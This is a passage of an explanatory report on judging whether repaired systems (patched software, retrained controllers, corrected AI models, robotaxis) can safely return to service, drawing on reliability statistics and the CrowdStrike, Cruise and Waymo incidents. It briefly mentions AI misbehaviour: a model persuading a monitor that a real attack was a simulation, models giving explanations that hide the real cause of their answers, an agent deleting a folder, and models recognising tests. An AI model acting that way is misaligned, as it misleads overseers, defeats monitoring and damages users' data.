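| Clean demands | Confidence if the fault caused 1 failure in 100 | Confidence if it caused 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
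| 100 | 92% | 82% |
| 300 | 99% | 84% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many demands to rule out. The engineers therefore need to know the failure rate measured before the fix, and the demands after it must be of the kind that triggered the fault. With the Therac-25, confidence would have stayed at 80% after any number of treatments typed slowly.

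This calculation leaves out new faults introduced by the fix, although a substantial share of the fixes in the study of operating systems were wrong. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the fix worked cleanly, a 20% chance that the old fault remains, and a 5% chance that the fix replaced it with a new fault that causes one failure in 2,000 demands. After 300 clean demands, the chance that the fix worked cleanly is about 93%, not 99%. The chance that the old fault remains has fallen to about 1%, but the chance of a new fault has risen slightly, to 5.4%, because the clean run has mostly ruled out the old fault and hardly tested for the new one. Regression tests and review have to address that remaining doubt.

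### Automated cars and the value of prior confidence

The 80% starting belief in this example needs a basis of its own, and for very rare failures the starting belief can matter more than the test. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A company would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, according to a widely cited RAND Corporation study. That figure is three divided by the human fatality rate per mile.

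*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recalculated it using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires an assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody can honestly do for a new car. The conservative version requires only a claim the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." The method then finds the worst way to distribute the remaining 10% across the possible failure rates.

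With a clean record, the worst case is that if the car is more dangerous than human drivers, its fatality rate is only just above theirs. A far more dangerous car would soon have a fatal crash, but one that is barely unacceptable can drive many miles without one. The calculation then has the same form as the one for the doubtful fix. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles, and one who starts with 10% needs 476 million.

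So strong prior confidence replaces about 200 million miles of driving, and a company has an obvious reason to claim it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that can stop the car and does not depend on machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. A company that claims 90% confidence without something like that is only stating an opinion.

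Researchers concluded in the 1990s that civil aviation, like cars, needs other evidence, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025). IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

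### Carrying a record over to a new version

Companies update their cars long before they have driven 69 million miles. Standard statistical methods treat any change as cancelling the earlier record. Zhao and colleagues asked how much of it could survive. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor started with 90% confidence in it. The number of further miles depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

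- **Certain:** no further miles.
- **99% sure:** about 19 million.
- **80% sure:** about 170 million.

The last number is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than a human driver, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. Verifying the new version directly may provide stronger evidence than the old version's miles.

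In this model, a longer clean record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one, because it makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the assessor has no assurance that the new version is equally safe. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that the problem disappears if the assessor has grounds to expect an improvement however safe the old version was. Adding an independent monitor that can only prevent accidents provides such grounds, but retraining a driving model generally does not, since the training may have altered anything.

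An assessment of new software is also optimistic if it starts from what engineers believed about the old software's failure rate, even when the new software is certain to be at least as good. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The improvement may have turned a very bad failure rate, which testing would quickly expose, into a moderately bad one that testing can miss. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is about one in 38,000, whereas using the old belief directly would give about one in 112,000.

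### Asking about the next year only

To decide whether to keep its self-driving cars on the road next year, a company may need only the probability that they will get through the year without a mishap, not their failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) calculate this kind of probability in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. If an assessor is 90% sure at the start that the self-driving system has no dangerous design fault, then after any period without a mishap, the assessor can be at least 94% sure that there will be none in five times as much future operation. For a fleet of constant size, two months without a mishap would give this assurance for the next ten months.

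An error-free record supports confidence for a shorter time when the fleet is growing. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, a year without mishaps supports the same confidence for only about another year and a half, and for even less time if production speeds up.

This question is more practical than the one about 275 million miles, but the answer depends mostly on the 90% that the assessor started with. An assessor who starts at 50% can be equally confident about only a fifth as much future operation as the system has already completed.

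### Which demands count

A robotaxi company can report many trips and still have very little evidence about how its cars handle stopped school buses. If a car meets a stopped bus once in 5,000 trips, 100,000 error-free trips include about 20 such encounters. With no failures in 20 encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the car's failure rate at stopped buses is about 14%, or one in seven.

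A problem can also go unnoticed when the demands that expose it are rare. Suppose one in 20 of these meetings happens in the dark, and the car fails at one in ten of those but never in daylight. Its overall failure rate is then one in 200, so it has a 61% chance of getting through 100 ordinary meetings without a failure (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If testers stage 30 meetings in the dark, it has only a 4% chance of getting through them all (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The company would need about 600 meetings on the road to include 30 in the dark.

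Testers therefore have to seek out rare situations, stage them on a closed road or simulate them. But they can't add the results to the ordinary record as if both involved the same kind of demand. If the car handles 300 staged meetings in the dark, its failure rate there is probably below 1%. Since meetings in the dark are a twentieth of all meetings, they would then contribute at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. The company can't infer anything about daylight from the 300 successes. Engineers use a more elaborate version of this calculation, called importance sampling, in which they test rare, dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then reduce the weight of each result to match.

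Staged tests cover only situations that someone thought of, and a simulation can omit important details of the real environment, as OpenAI's simulated conversations did. Ordinary operation can reveal what the testers did not expect, so a return to service needs both kinds of evidence, counted separately.

### A controller's clean six months

A clean record is much weaker evidence about a person, because nobody can put a controller through 4,603 near-collisions. Suppose a typical controller averages one detected error every five years, and errors occur at random at a steady rate *λ*. The probability of a clean period of length *t* is then e^(−*λt*). Over six months, this is e^(−0.1), or 0.90, for the typical controller and e^(−0.3), or 0.74, for one who is three times as prone to error.

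Both will probably have a clean six months, so having one hardly distinguishes them. If a supervisor thinks it equally likely that a returning controller is typical or three times worse, a clean six months raises the probability of "typical" from 50% to 55%. To reach 95%, the supervisor would have to wait more than seven years. By then the controller's skill, health and workload would have changed, and the calculation would no longer apply. (Some of the improvement may also be regression to the mean.)

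Supervisors have to judge people by their technique, because they can observe it many times a day. In the earlier example of the controller who missed wrong readbacks, someone as good as her colleagues would pass the simulator test 92% of the time, and someone who still had the weakness would pass only 9% of the time. If the supervisor again began by thinking it 50% likely that the weakness was gone, a pass would raise that probability to 91%.

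One day of testing can therefore show more than several years without an incident, if the examiner tests whatever caused the error. If the controller lost separation because she was exhausted, her readbacks during the test could be perfect and she would be no less likely to lose separation again.

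## How assurance differs between a retrained person and patched software

The same passed test or clean record is worth different amounts for a retrained controller, a patched program and a corrected AI model.

### What the earlier record is worth

A person's record is still useful evidence after retraining because learning one skill rarely destroys another. But illness or a long absence can erode old skills, and twenty years of good landings are little evidence that a pilot can use a new navigation unit.

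A changed program is strictly a new version with no record of its own, but engineers can still rely on part of the old record if they can show that the change was contained. In the train example, the final patch altered only where the alarm got its speed. The doors' past performance still counts as evidence, provided that the alarm can't slow the doors down or overwrite the data they use. Designers of safety-critical systems often guarantee this through partitioning, which gives each function its own memory and its own share of the processor's time.

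An AI model's abilities are not separated in a comparable way. Developers can train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, but the add-on can affect every answer the model gives while it is in use.

### "Proven in use"

The safety standard IEC 61508 lets a company use a component's service history as evidence even if nobody developed the component under the standard. Such a component is "proven in use". Under the standard's 2010 edition, the main conditions are:

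- The component does a clearly restricted and specified job.
- The history belongs to one specific configuration of it.
- The earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough. Engineers have to analyse and test any differences.
- Documents show that dangerous faults are unlikely enough for the level of safety the job requires.

The last condition is hard to meet unless users kept reliable records of operating time and failures. A patch creates a new configuration, so the company has to justify carrying over any of the old history. The error that led to the patch is part of that history and counts against the software.

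The European rocket Ariane 5 illustrates the condition about use. Its designers reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. On the first flight, in June 1996, the rocket's different flight path produced a speed value too large for the space the program reserved for it, and the navigation computer shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had just failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch. The software's record on Ariane 4 did not apply to the new rocket, even though nobody had introduced a new error into the code.

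A general-purpose AI model can hardly meet these conditions, because its job is unrestricted and users keep asking for new things. The claim is more plausible for a fixed version that does one narrow job, such as sorting scanned invoices from the same suppliers.

### What a passed test shows

A driving examiner who sees a candidate stop for a pedestrian in a red coat doesn't repeat the test with a blue coat. The examiner assumes that anyone who can see one pedestrian can see the other. Licence examinations can be short because people share so many abilities that a few tasks represent the rest. A machine that passes the same test may have learned to respond to the red coat, so it may not stop for a pedestrian in a blue one.

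In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) measured how badly this assumption can fail. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right and the average person 67%, but the model's successes did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. When 911 other people predicted the model's results, they expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people. They also lost more confidence in the model after seeing it fail a problem that people find easy than one they find hard. The model is long out of date, but people may reason about newer ones in the same way.

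In a second experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems to a person or an AI and saw the results. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are uncertain. An assessor could make the same mistake by clearing a repaired system on difficult cases and assuming that it can handle the easy ones.

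Tech Policy Press' *Using AI to Reform Government Is Much Harder Than It Looks* notes that a person who passes the bar exam can usually also do much of a lawyer's other work, but there is no evidence that this holds for an AI tool with the same score.

Conventional software can also pass one case and fail a nearly identical one, as the train's alarm did at 81 and 80.9 km/h. But engineers can read the code, find where its behaviour changes and test on both sides of that point. With an AI model, they mostly have to find such points by trying many variants. People sometimes fail close variants too, but an examiner has a much better idea of which ones a person is likely to fail.

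### One error and many copies

One controller's error is little evidence that a colleague will make the same one, unless both learned from the same bad manual or instructor. Copies of a program, however, share its faults.

Repairs differ in the same way. Suppose a railway retrains 3,000 drivers, and the course has an independent 5% chance of failing for each driver. About 150 drivers will still have the problem, almost certainly between 120 and 180. Now suppose the railway installs the same patch on 3,000 trains, with a 95% chance that it fixes all of them and a 5% chance that it fixes none. The average number of trains left unfixed is also 150, but the railway has to be ready for all 3,000 to still have the problem.

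Having many copies of the same software also makes it easier to gather evidence. If each of Waymo's 3,067 recalled cars meets one stopped bus, the company has 3,067 encounters to judge the same version by, while a controller has to build up her own record.

People generalize too readily from one AI system's failure to other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about systems that governments use for tasks such as allocating benefits. Learning that one algorithm had failed led participants to expect another to fail, more than learning of one official's failure led them to expect the same of another official. They seemed to see AI systems as much alike. This would be correct for two copies of one version, but government agencies usually build their systems separately or buy them from different suppliers.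 Anyone deciding whether one system's failure counts against another needs to find out what the two share, such as code, training data or a supplier.

### Explanations, remorse and fear of consequences

A controller who has made an error can explain what she saw and what she meant to do. Her explanation is useful if someone can check it. If she says she misses readbacks because she is typing, a supervisor can compare the recordings with her keystroke times.

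Remorse is harder to check, and anyone can express it. Suppose 90% of doctors who have corrected a problem write a convincing reflection for their tribunal, and so do 80% of those who haven't, perhaps with a lawyer's help. A tribunal that thought a doctor was 50% likely to have corrected the problem should raise that only to 53% after reading one. A lack of remorse can also mislead, because a doctor who honestly disputes the facts may appear to lack insight.

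A person's fear of losing their licence is some evidence that they won't commit another deliberate breach, but not that they won't have a lapse. Fear may also lead people to hide errors, which can make their record after returning to duty look better than their actual performance. Software has no such fear, but its manufacturer's fear of the consequences may lead it to test more carefully, and may also tempt it to describe the fault as narrowly as possible.

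Even honest people can be wrong about why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. None gave the stockings' position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reported something similar after giving language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

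A model's account of its own error can still suggest what to test. If an agent that deleted someone's folder says it relied on the folder's title, testers can change the title and see whether the behaviour changes. The evidence comes from that test, since the account alone can mislead. Anthropic's monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's claim that a real attack was a simulation.

A model's apology is even weaker evidence than a person's that the error won't recur. A person who has understood an error takes that understanding to the next shift, but a model that admits an error in one conversation normally starts the next with the same weights and no memory of the admission, unless developers have saved it or trained the model on it.

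### Restoring, replaying and inspecting

Engineers can restore the version that failed, repair one copy and leave another alone, then give both the same thousand inputs. If the program has no randomness, any difference in the results comes from the repair. With an AI model, they need enough runs to separate the repair's effect from chance. The comparison also rules out regression to the mean, because the unrepaired copy faces the same situations. A manager who retrains controllers can almost never get such a clean comparison.

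Engineers can try three repairs on three copies of the software and discard two. A supervisor who chooses the wrong retraining course for a controller can't return her to the state she was in before it. She will remember both the course and the test, so a second attempt starts from different conditions.

Restoring a program does not undo its actions, such as sending money or deleting files. It also does not recreate the conditions in which the program failed, and this limited OpenAI's replays of its long-running model. Engineers can copy and compare every weight in an AI model but can interpret few of them. Nobody can copy a person, but a supervisor can ask her questions while she works, and she may notice that she is struggling and ask for help.

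### Whom people trust after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied whether people abandon a machine more readily than a human after seeing it make mistakes. In five studies, participants bet money on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Some predicted how well business students would do, and others ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The humans' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the first task and 90–97% larger in the second.

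In four of the studies, the researchers randomly varied what participants saw before choosing. The largest had 1,036 participants and used the airline task. *Reproducing the original findings*, a later reanalysis of the same data, gives these counts:

| What participants saw first | Number who chose the model |
|---|---|
| No results | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
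| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

The reanalysis confirms the original calculations but is not a new experiment. Of the people who saw both sets of results across all five studies, 83% saw the model do better.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the large study, people who had seen no results expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, while those who had seen its results expected about 15. It managed 6. The second group's estimate was closer, but they made the mistake of betting on a forecaster that was even worse than the model.

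Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, ran seven preregistered studies to test how much this belief matters. In one, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to assess someone's personality. Only 26.7% chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. The share was 50.5% when they read that it had been right 80% of the time, and 66.3% when they read that its accuracy had risen from 60% to 80% over a year.

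That last preference makes sense. The algorithm was right 60% of the time in the first three months, 70% in the first six and 80% over the whole year. If it made assessments at a steady rate, it was right about 90% of the time in the second half.

Another of the studies asked 200 people whether they or an algorithm should judge the quality of an artwork. When the researchers called it an "algorithm", 43.6% chose it, and when they called it a "machine learning algorithm", 66.7% did. Participants had no information about its accuracy in either case. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports a similar effect from a "learning" label in five studies with 1,167 participants. This is worrying because a company could use such a label to win back trust after an error without repairing anything.

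The kind of mistake also affects trust. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. These answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others were stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Most of the chatbot's answers overall were very useful, yet 39% of parents chose a link to it over a link to articles after seeing the strange mistakes, compared with 49% after the more human ones.

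Other studies have found no aversion to algorithms, or a preference for them. According to a summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) found that people were more likely to follow the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. This can fit with the earlier result, since most people in the airline study who had not seen the model's mistakes chose the model. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) conflicts with that result directly. It found no aversion immediately after bad advice, though with only 87 participants it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Antoniou's preregistered experiment in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) found no general preference for human answers when people evaluated answers to economic questions.

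Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that an error soon after people started using an algorithm substantially reduced their reliance on it for a long time, while a later error had a smaller, temporary effect. The difference disappeared when users had more control over how to use the predictions.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public. Both groups rejected a machine's correct advice more often than they accepted its wrong advice. This shows an aversion to machines only if they would have accepted the same advice from a person.

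People's average aversion to AI appears to be small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context and often results from how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not need to be personal.

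These experiments measure whether people choose to rely on a system, mostly in low-stakes tasks and without any repair after an error. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how the public would react to a repaired aircraft or robotaxi, and no evidence of whether it is safe.

Trust can still affect safety. Hospital staff in Yakima did not suspect an overdose partly because they believed AECL's claim about its new safety devices. Distrust can also be dangerous, if a crew ignores a repaired warning that now works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), people used an imperfect algorithm more when they could adjust its forecasts, and their results improved because the algorithm was better than they were. The same encouragement to use a worse algorithm would have done harm. A decision-maker should therefore establish how safe the system is before trying to change how much people trust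 it.

### The comparison

| | Retrained person | Patched conventional software | Corrected AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier record** | Mostly still counts | Counts for parts that engineers can show the patch did not affect | Counts for little after fine-tuning, which can have side effects anywhere |
| **A passed test** | A few tasks represent many, because people share abilities | Covers the tested cases, and the code helps engineers choose others | Needs many fresh variants, and the model may recognise the test |
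| **One operator's error** | Weak evidence about colleagues | Strong evidence about every copy of the version | Strong evidence about every copy, though instructions and tools can change the behaviour |
| **A repair that fails** | Leaves one person unfit | Can leave every copy unfit | Can leave every copy unfit |
| **Explanation of the error** | Useful if someone can check it | Comes from the engineers | Suggests what to test |
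| **Fear of consequences** | Discourages deliberate breaches, may encourage hiding errors | Affects only the manufacturer | Affects only the developer and the company using it |
| **Going back** | Impossible | Possible if someone kept the old version and it still works with current data | Possible if someone kept the old weights |
| **Repeated testing** | A few times, and the person remembers | Thousands of identical runs | Thousands of runs, with results that vary |
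| **Best evidence for a return** | A test of the specific weakness, then observed work | A reproduced failure that the patch removes, impact analysis and regression tests | Fresh variants, a comparison with the old model and limits that work independently of the model |

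## Returning a system to service in stages, and withdrawing it again

A company that updates every copy of a program at once can break them all, as the US security company CrowdStrike did on July 19, 2024.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC the company sent its customers' computers a file describing new signs of attack to look for. The file made the program try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million computers. Many of them crashed whenever they started and couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

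CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, explains why the company had trusted the file. Engineers had tested this type of file in March, and several such files had worked without trouble in April, but none of those had used the 21st item. An automatic checker passed the July file because it wrongly assumed that the program would supply 21 items. The company released new versions of the program gradually but sent these files to everyone at once. If it had first sent the July file to one computer in 1,000, about 8,500 would have crashed, and someone would probably have noticed within minutes. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages too.

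### The stages

The table's example is a robotaxi with repaired school-bus software. Companies often combine stages, for instance by starting with a few cars in one city.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What allows the next step | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on recorded data | Whether the new version repeats known failures | It handles the recorded failures and fresh variants of them | It repeats a known failure |
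| Running alongside, without control | Where it disagrees with the version that is driving | Reviewers can explain every disagreement at a stopped bus | It would have passed a bus that it should have waited for |
| Operation under a human supervisor | How other road users react to what it does | It completes a set number of encounters without help | The supervisor has to prevent an illegal pass |
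| A small share of the fleet | Faults that a supervisor's presence hid | It does no worse than the other cars over a set number of encounters | It does worse, or makes one serious error |
| Limited places and hours | Local differences, such as bus lights and road layouts | Each place meets the standard separately | It fails in one place, and the company withdraws it there |
| Full service | Rare faults, and changes in the surroundings | Nothing further, but monitoring continues | It reaches a withdrawal trigger |

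The traffic in a recording can't react to the new version. If the old version drove off after four seconds and the new one waits, the recording can't show what the bus driver or the cars behind would have done. Running the new version alongside the approved one on live data adds unrecorded situations but has the same limitation.

Under a human supervisor, the system's decisions have real consequences for the first time. The supervisor may prevent a failure that would have counted against the system, so engineers have to work out what the system would have done without help. Supervisors also get bored. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its supervisor was looking at a phone.

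How long a small share of the fleet should run an update before the rest receives it depends on how quickly a fault would show. CrowdStrike's fault would have shown almost immediately. Suppose instead that 3,000 robotaxis meet 2,000 stopped school buses a week, and the company installs a patch on 30 of them. Those 30 cars meet about 20 buses a week, so they need 15 weeks to reach 300 encounters. Even 300 encounters without a failure would only show that the failure rate is probably below about one in 100. The company can shorten the wait by sending the updated cars past more school bus stops, with supervisors on board.

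Meanwhile, the other 2,970 cars still have the fault, so a staged repair protects the public only if the company also restricts the cars it has not yet repaired.

### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to go back to human supervisors after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

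On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said that the video Cruise first showed it ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported later that Cruise staff had played the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

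Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay stationary after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that, without the update, such a collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, confirming the repair by driving would take about 30 million miles without a recurrence, and Cruise's driverless cars had covered only about 5 million.

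Repairing the software was not enough, because the department had to rely on Cruise's own analysis and tests. A company that has left out the worst part of an incident has to show that its reports are complete before a regulator can give its test results much weight. The department set no time limit on the suspension. Cruise had to apply for reinstatement and satisfy the department's requirements, and it needed separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

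Cruise restarted in Phoenix in the spring of 2024, then in Dallas and Houston. People first drove the cars to collect map data, then sat behind the wheel while the software drove. That autumn, Cruise returned to the San Francisco area with human drivers on board. In December, before Cruise had resumed driverless service, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Its decision therefore does not show that the software had failed its supervised stage.

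### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator pulled out of a side street where a school bus had stopped. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a federal inquiry on October 17 after a media report of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It thought similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

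In October, Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to the August software release. According to the recall report that NHTSA published, a company safety committee decided on October 30 not to wait for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed the patch in stages between November 5 and 17. Cars that had not yet received the patch kept driving near schools.

All 519 of the Austin school district's buses carry cameras that record illegal passing. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a November 20 letter from the district's lawyers, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began. Five came after November 5, by which time Waymo had told the district about the update. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district demanded that Waymo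 stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Those five violations did not yet prove that the patch had failed, since some of the cars may not have received it. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, the last on November 14, three days before it finished the rollout. To determine whether the patch failed, investigators need to know which version each car was running. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this on December 3, and for how often each car had met a stopped school bus.

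Waymo refused to stop operating during school hours. The school district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, 2025, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*). On November 24 the federal regulator asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on December 5 and filed it on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles but involved no new repair, because all of them already had the November software. Waymo believed its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

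In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. More violations followed that month. The incident in which a car passed a bus because a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" happened at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. According to the NTSB, another Waymo incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route.

The November patch could not have prevented the assistant's error, but the pause the district wanted would have, because it would have kept the car off the road at that hour. In December, the regulator had also asked Waymo what criteria its remote assistants used for letting a car pass a stopped bus.

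There may be other causes. Waymo blames a software release from August 2025, but Atlanta's schools count nine violations since May of that year, according to Blad. If any happened before August, the release can't have caused those.

The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The same day, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle, leaving her with minor injuries. No school bus was involved, and federal agencies are investigating this case separately. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

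### Waymo's record and the drivers who stop after one ticket

Waymo replied to the NTSB that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, that the Austin incidents caused no collisions, and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do. It also pointed to its lower rate of pedestrian injuries.

A police official in Austin made a different comparison in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). About 98% of the drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo received 24 tickets. But Waymo's tickets come from a whole fleet, while one private driver meets few buses and would often avoid a second ticket by luck. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met.

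Waymo also said its performance had improved materially since the update. This can't be confirmed or ruled out from the Austin count. The first 19 violations occurred over about 13 school weeks, or roughly 1.5 a week. The next five occurred over about five school weeks, excluding holidays, ending in mid-January. At the old rate, the district would have expected about seven in that period, with a more than one-in-four chance of five or fewer. If Waymo was driving more by then, its violations per school bus encountered may have fallen further than the count suggests.

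### How regulators check a remedy afterwards

American manufacturers can install a recall remedy without first proving to NHTSA that it works. If failures continue, the agency can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate or the recall covered enough vehicles, and this can lead to a further recall. A query can come long after the repair. NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) lists 63 reports of problems after a 2019 recall. The agency opened that query in June 2025 and closed it in December.

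In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system appeared to play a part. Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver. In April 2024 the agency opened a recall query because of the results of its own early tests and crashes in cars that had the update. It was also concerned that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The following month the agency wrote to Tesla, citing 20 crashes since the remedy. The query was still open in 2025, more than a year after it began.

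Tesla's remedy depends on changing how drivers behave, so crashes after the update are not enough to show that it failed. The agency would have to compare the crash rate per mile of Autopilot use before and after the update, and account for owners who turned off part of the remedy.

A recall query into Waymo's repair, covering 2,895 vehicles, opened on November 6, 2026. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the repair, so it did not end the behaviour, but it may still have had some effect. The new release was in wide use on Waymo's cars for only about two months before the repair was complete, and much more time has passed since. Most incidents could therefore fall after the repair even if the rate per bus had dropped. Outsiders can't calculate that rate because the agency's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most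 Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reports. That period includes the summer holidays, so suppose the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week for about 22 school weeks, or 44,000 in all. If every illegal pass led to a citation, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 15,000. If only one in ten did, the limit would be about one in 1,500. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has published a conclusion about the cause of the later incidents.

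### Two returns to the freeway

In another case, Waymo restricted its cars more readily, and it set a different condition for their return each time. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures better. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had identified and addressed the root causes, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began installing new software on June 16 and began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

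The safety researcher Philip Koopman was not reassured. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he points out that Waymo had also kept operating after quick fixes for school buses and flooded roads, and that further incidents followed each time. For the floods, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Koopman argues that companies will struggle to keep track of every real-world hazard in time to steer cars around it.

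His objection is strongest against restrictions that depend on correctly identifying dangerous places, such as those based on a list of roadworks. The Austin district's request avoided this problem because it depended only on the time of day, with cars coming off the road at 5:20 a.m. But the requested hours total more than eight a day and include both commuting peaks, so the restriction would have been a much greater burden on Waymo and its passengers than avoiding a few streets.

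### Writing withdrawal triggers in advance

A withdrawal trigger is an event, or a rate of events, at which the company takes the system off duty again. The company should set it before the system returns, along with who counts the events, what will be withdrawn, and what would allow another return. If it waits for an incident to make these decisions, it will make them knowing exactly how much a halt would cost.

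The triggers below are for the school-bus failure, and all the numbers are invented. The fleet again meets 2,000 stopped buses a week. The company, the school districts and the regulator have agreed on a limit of one illegal pass per 10,000 stopped buses.

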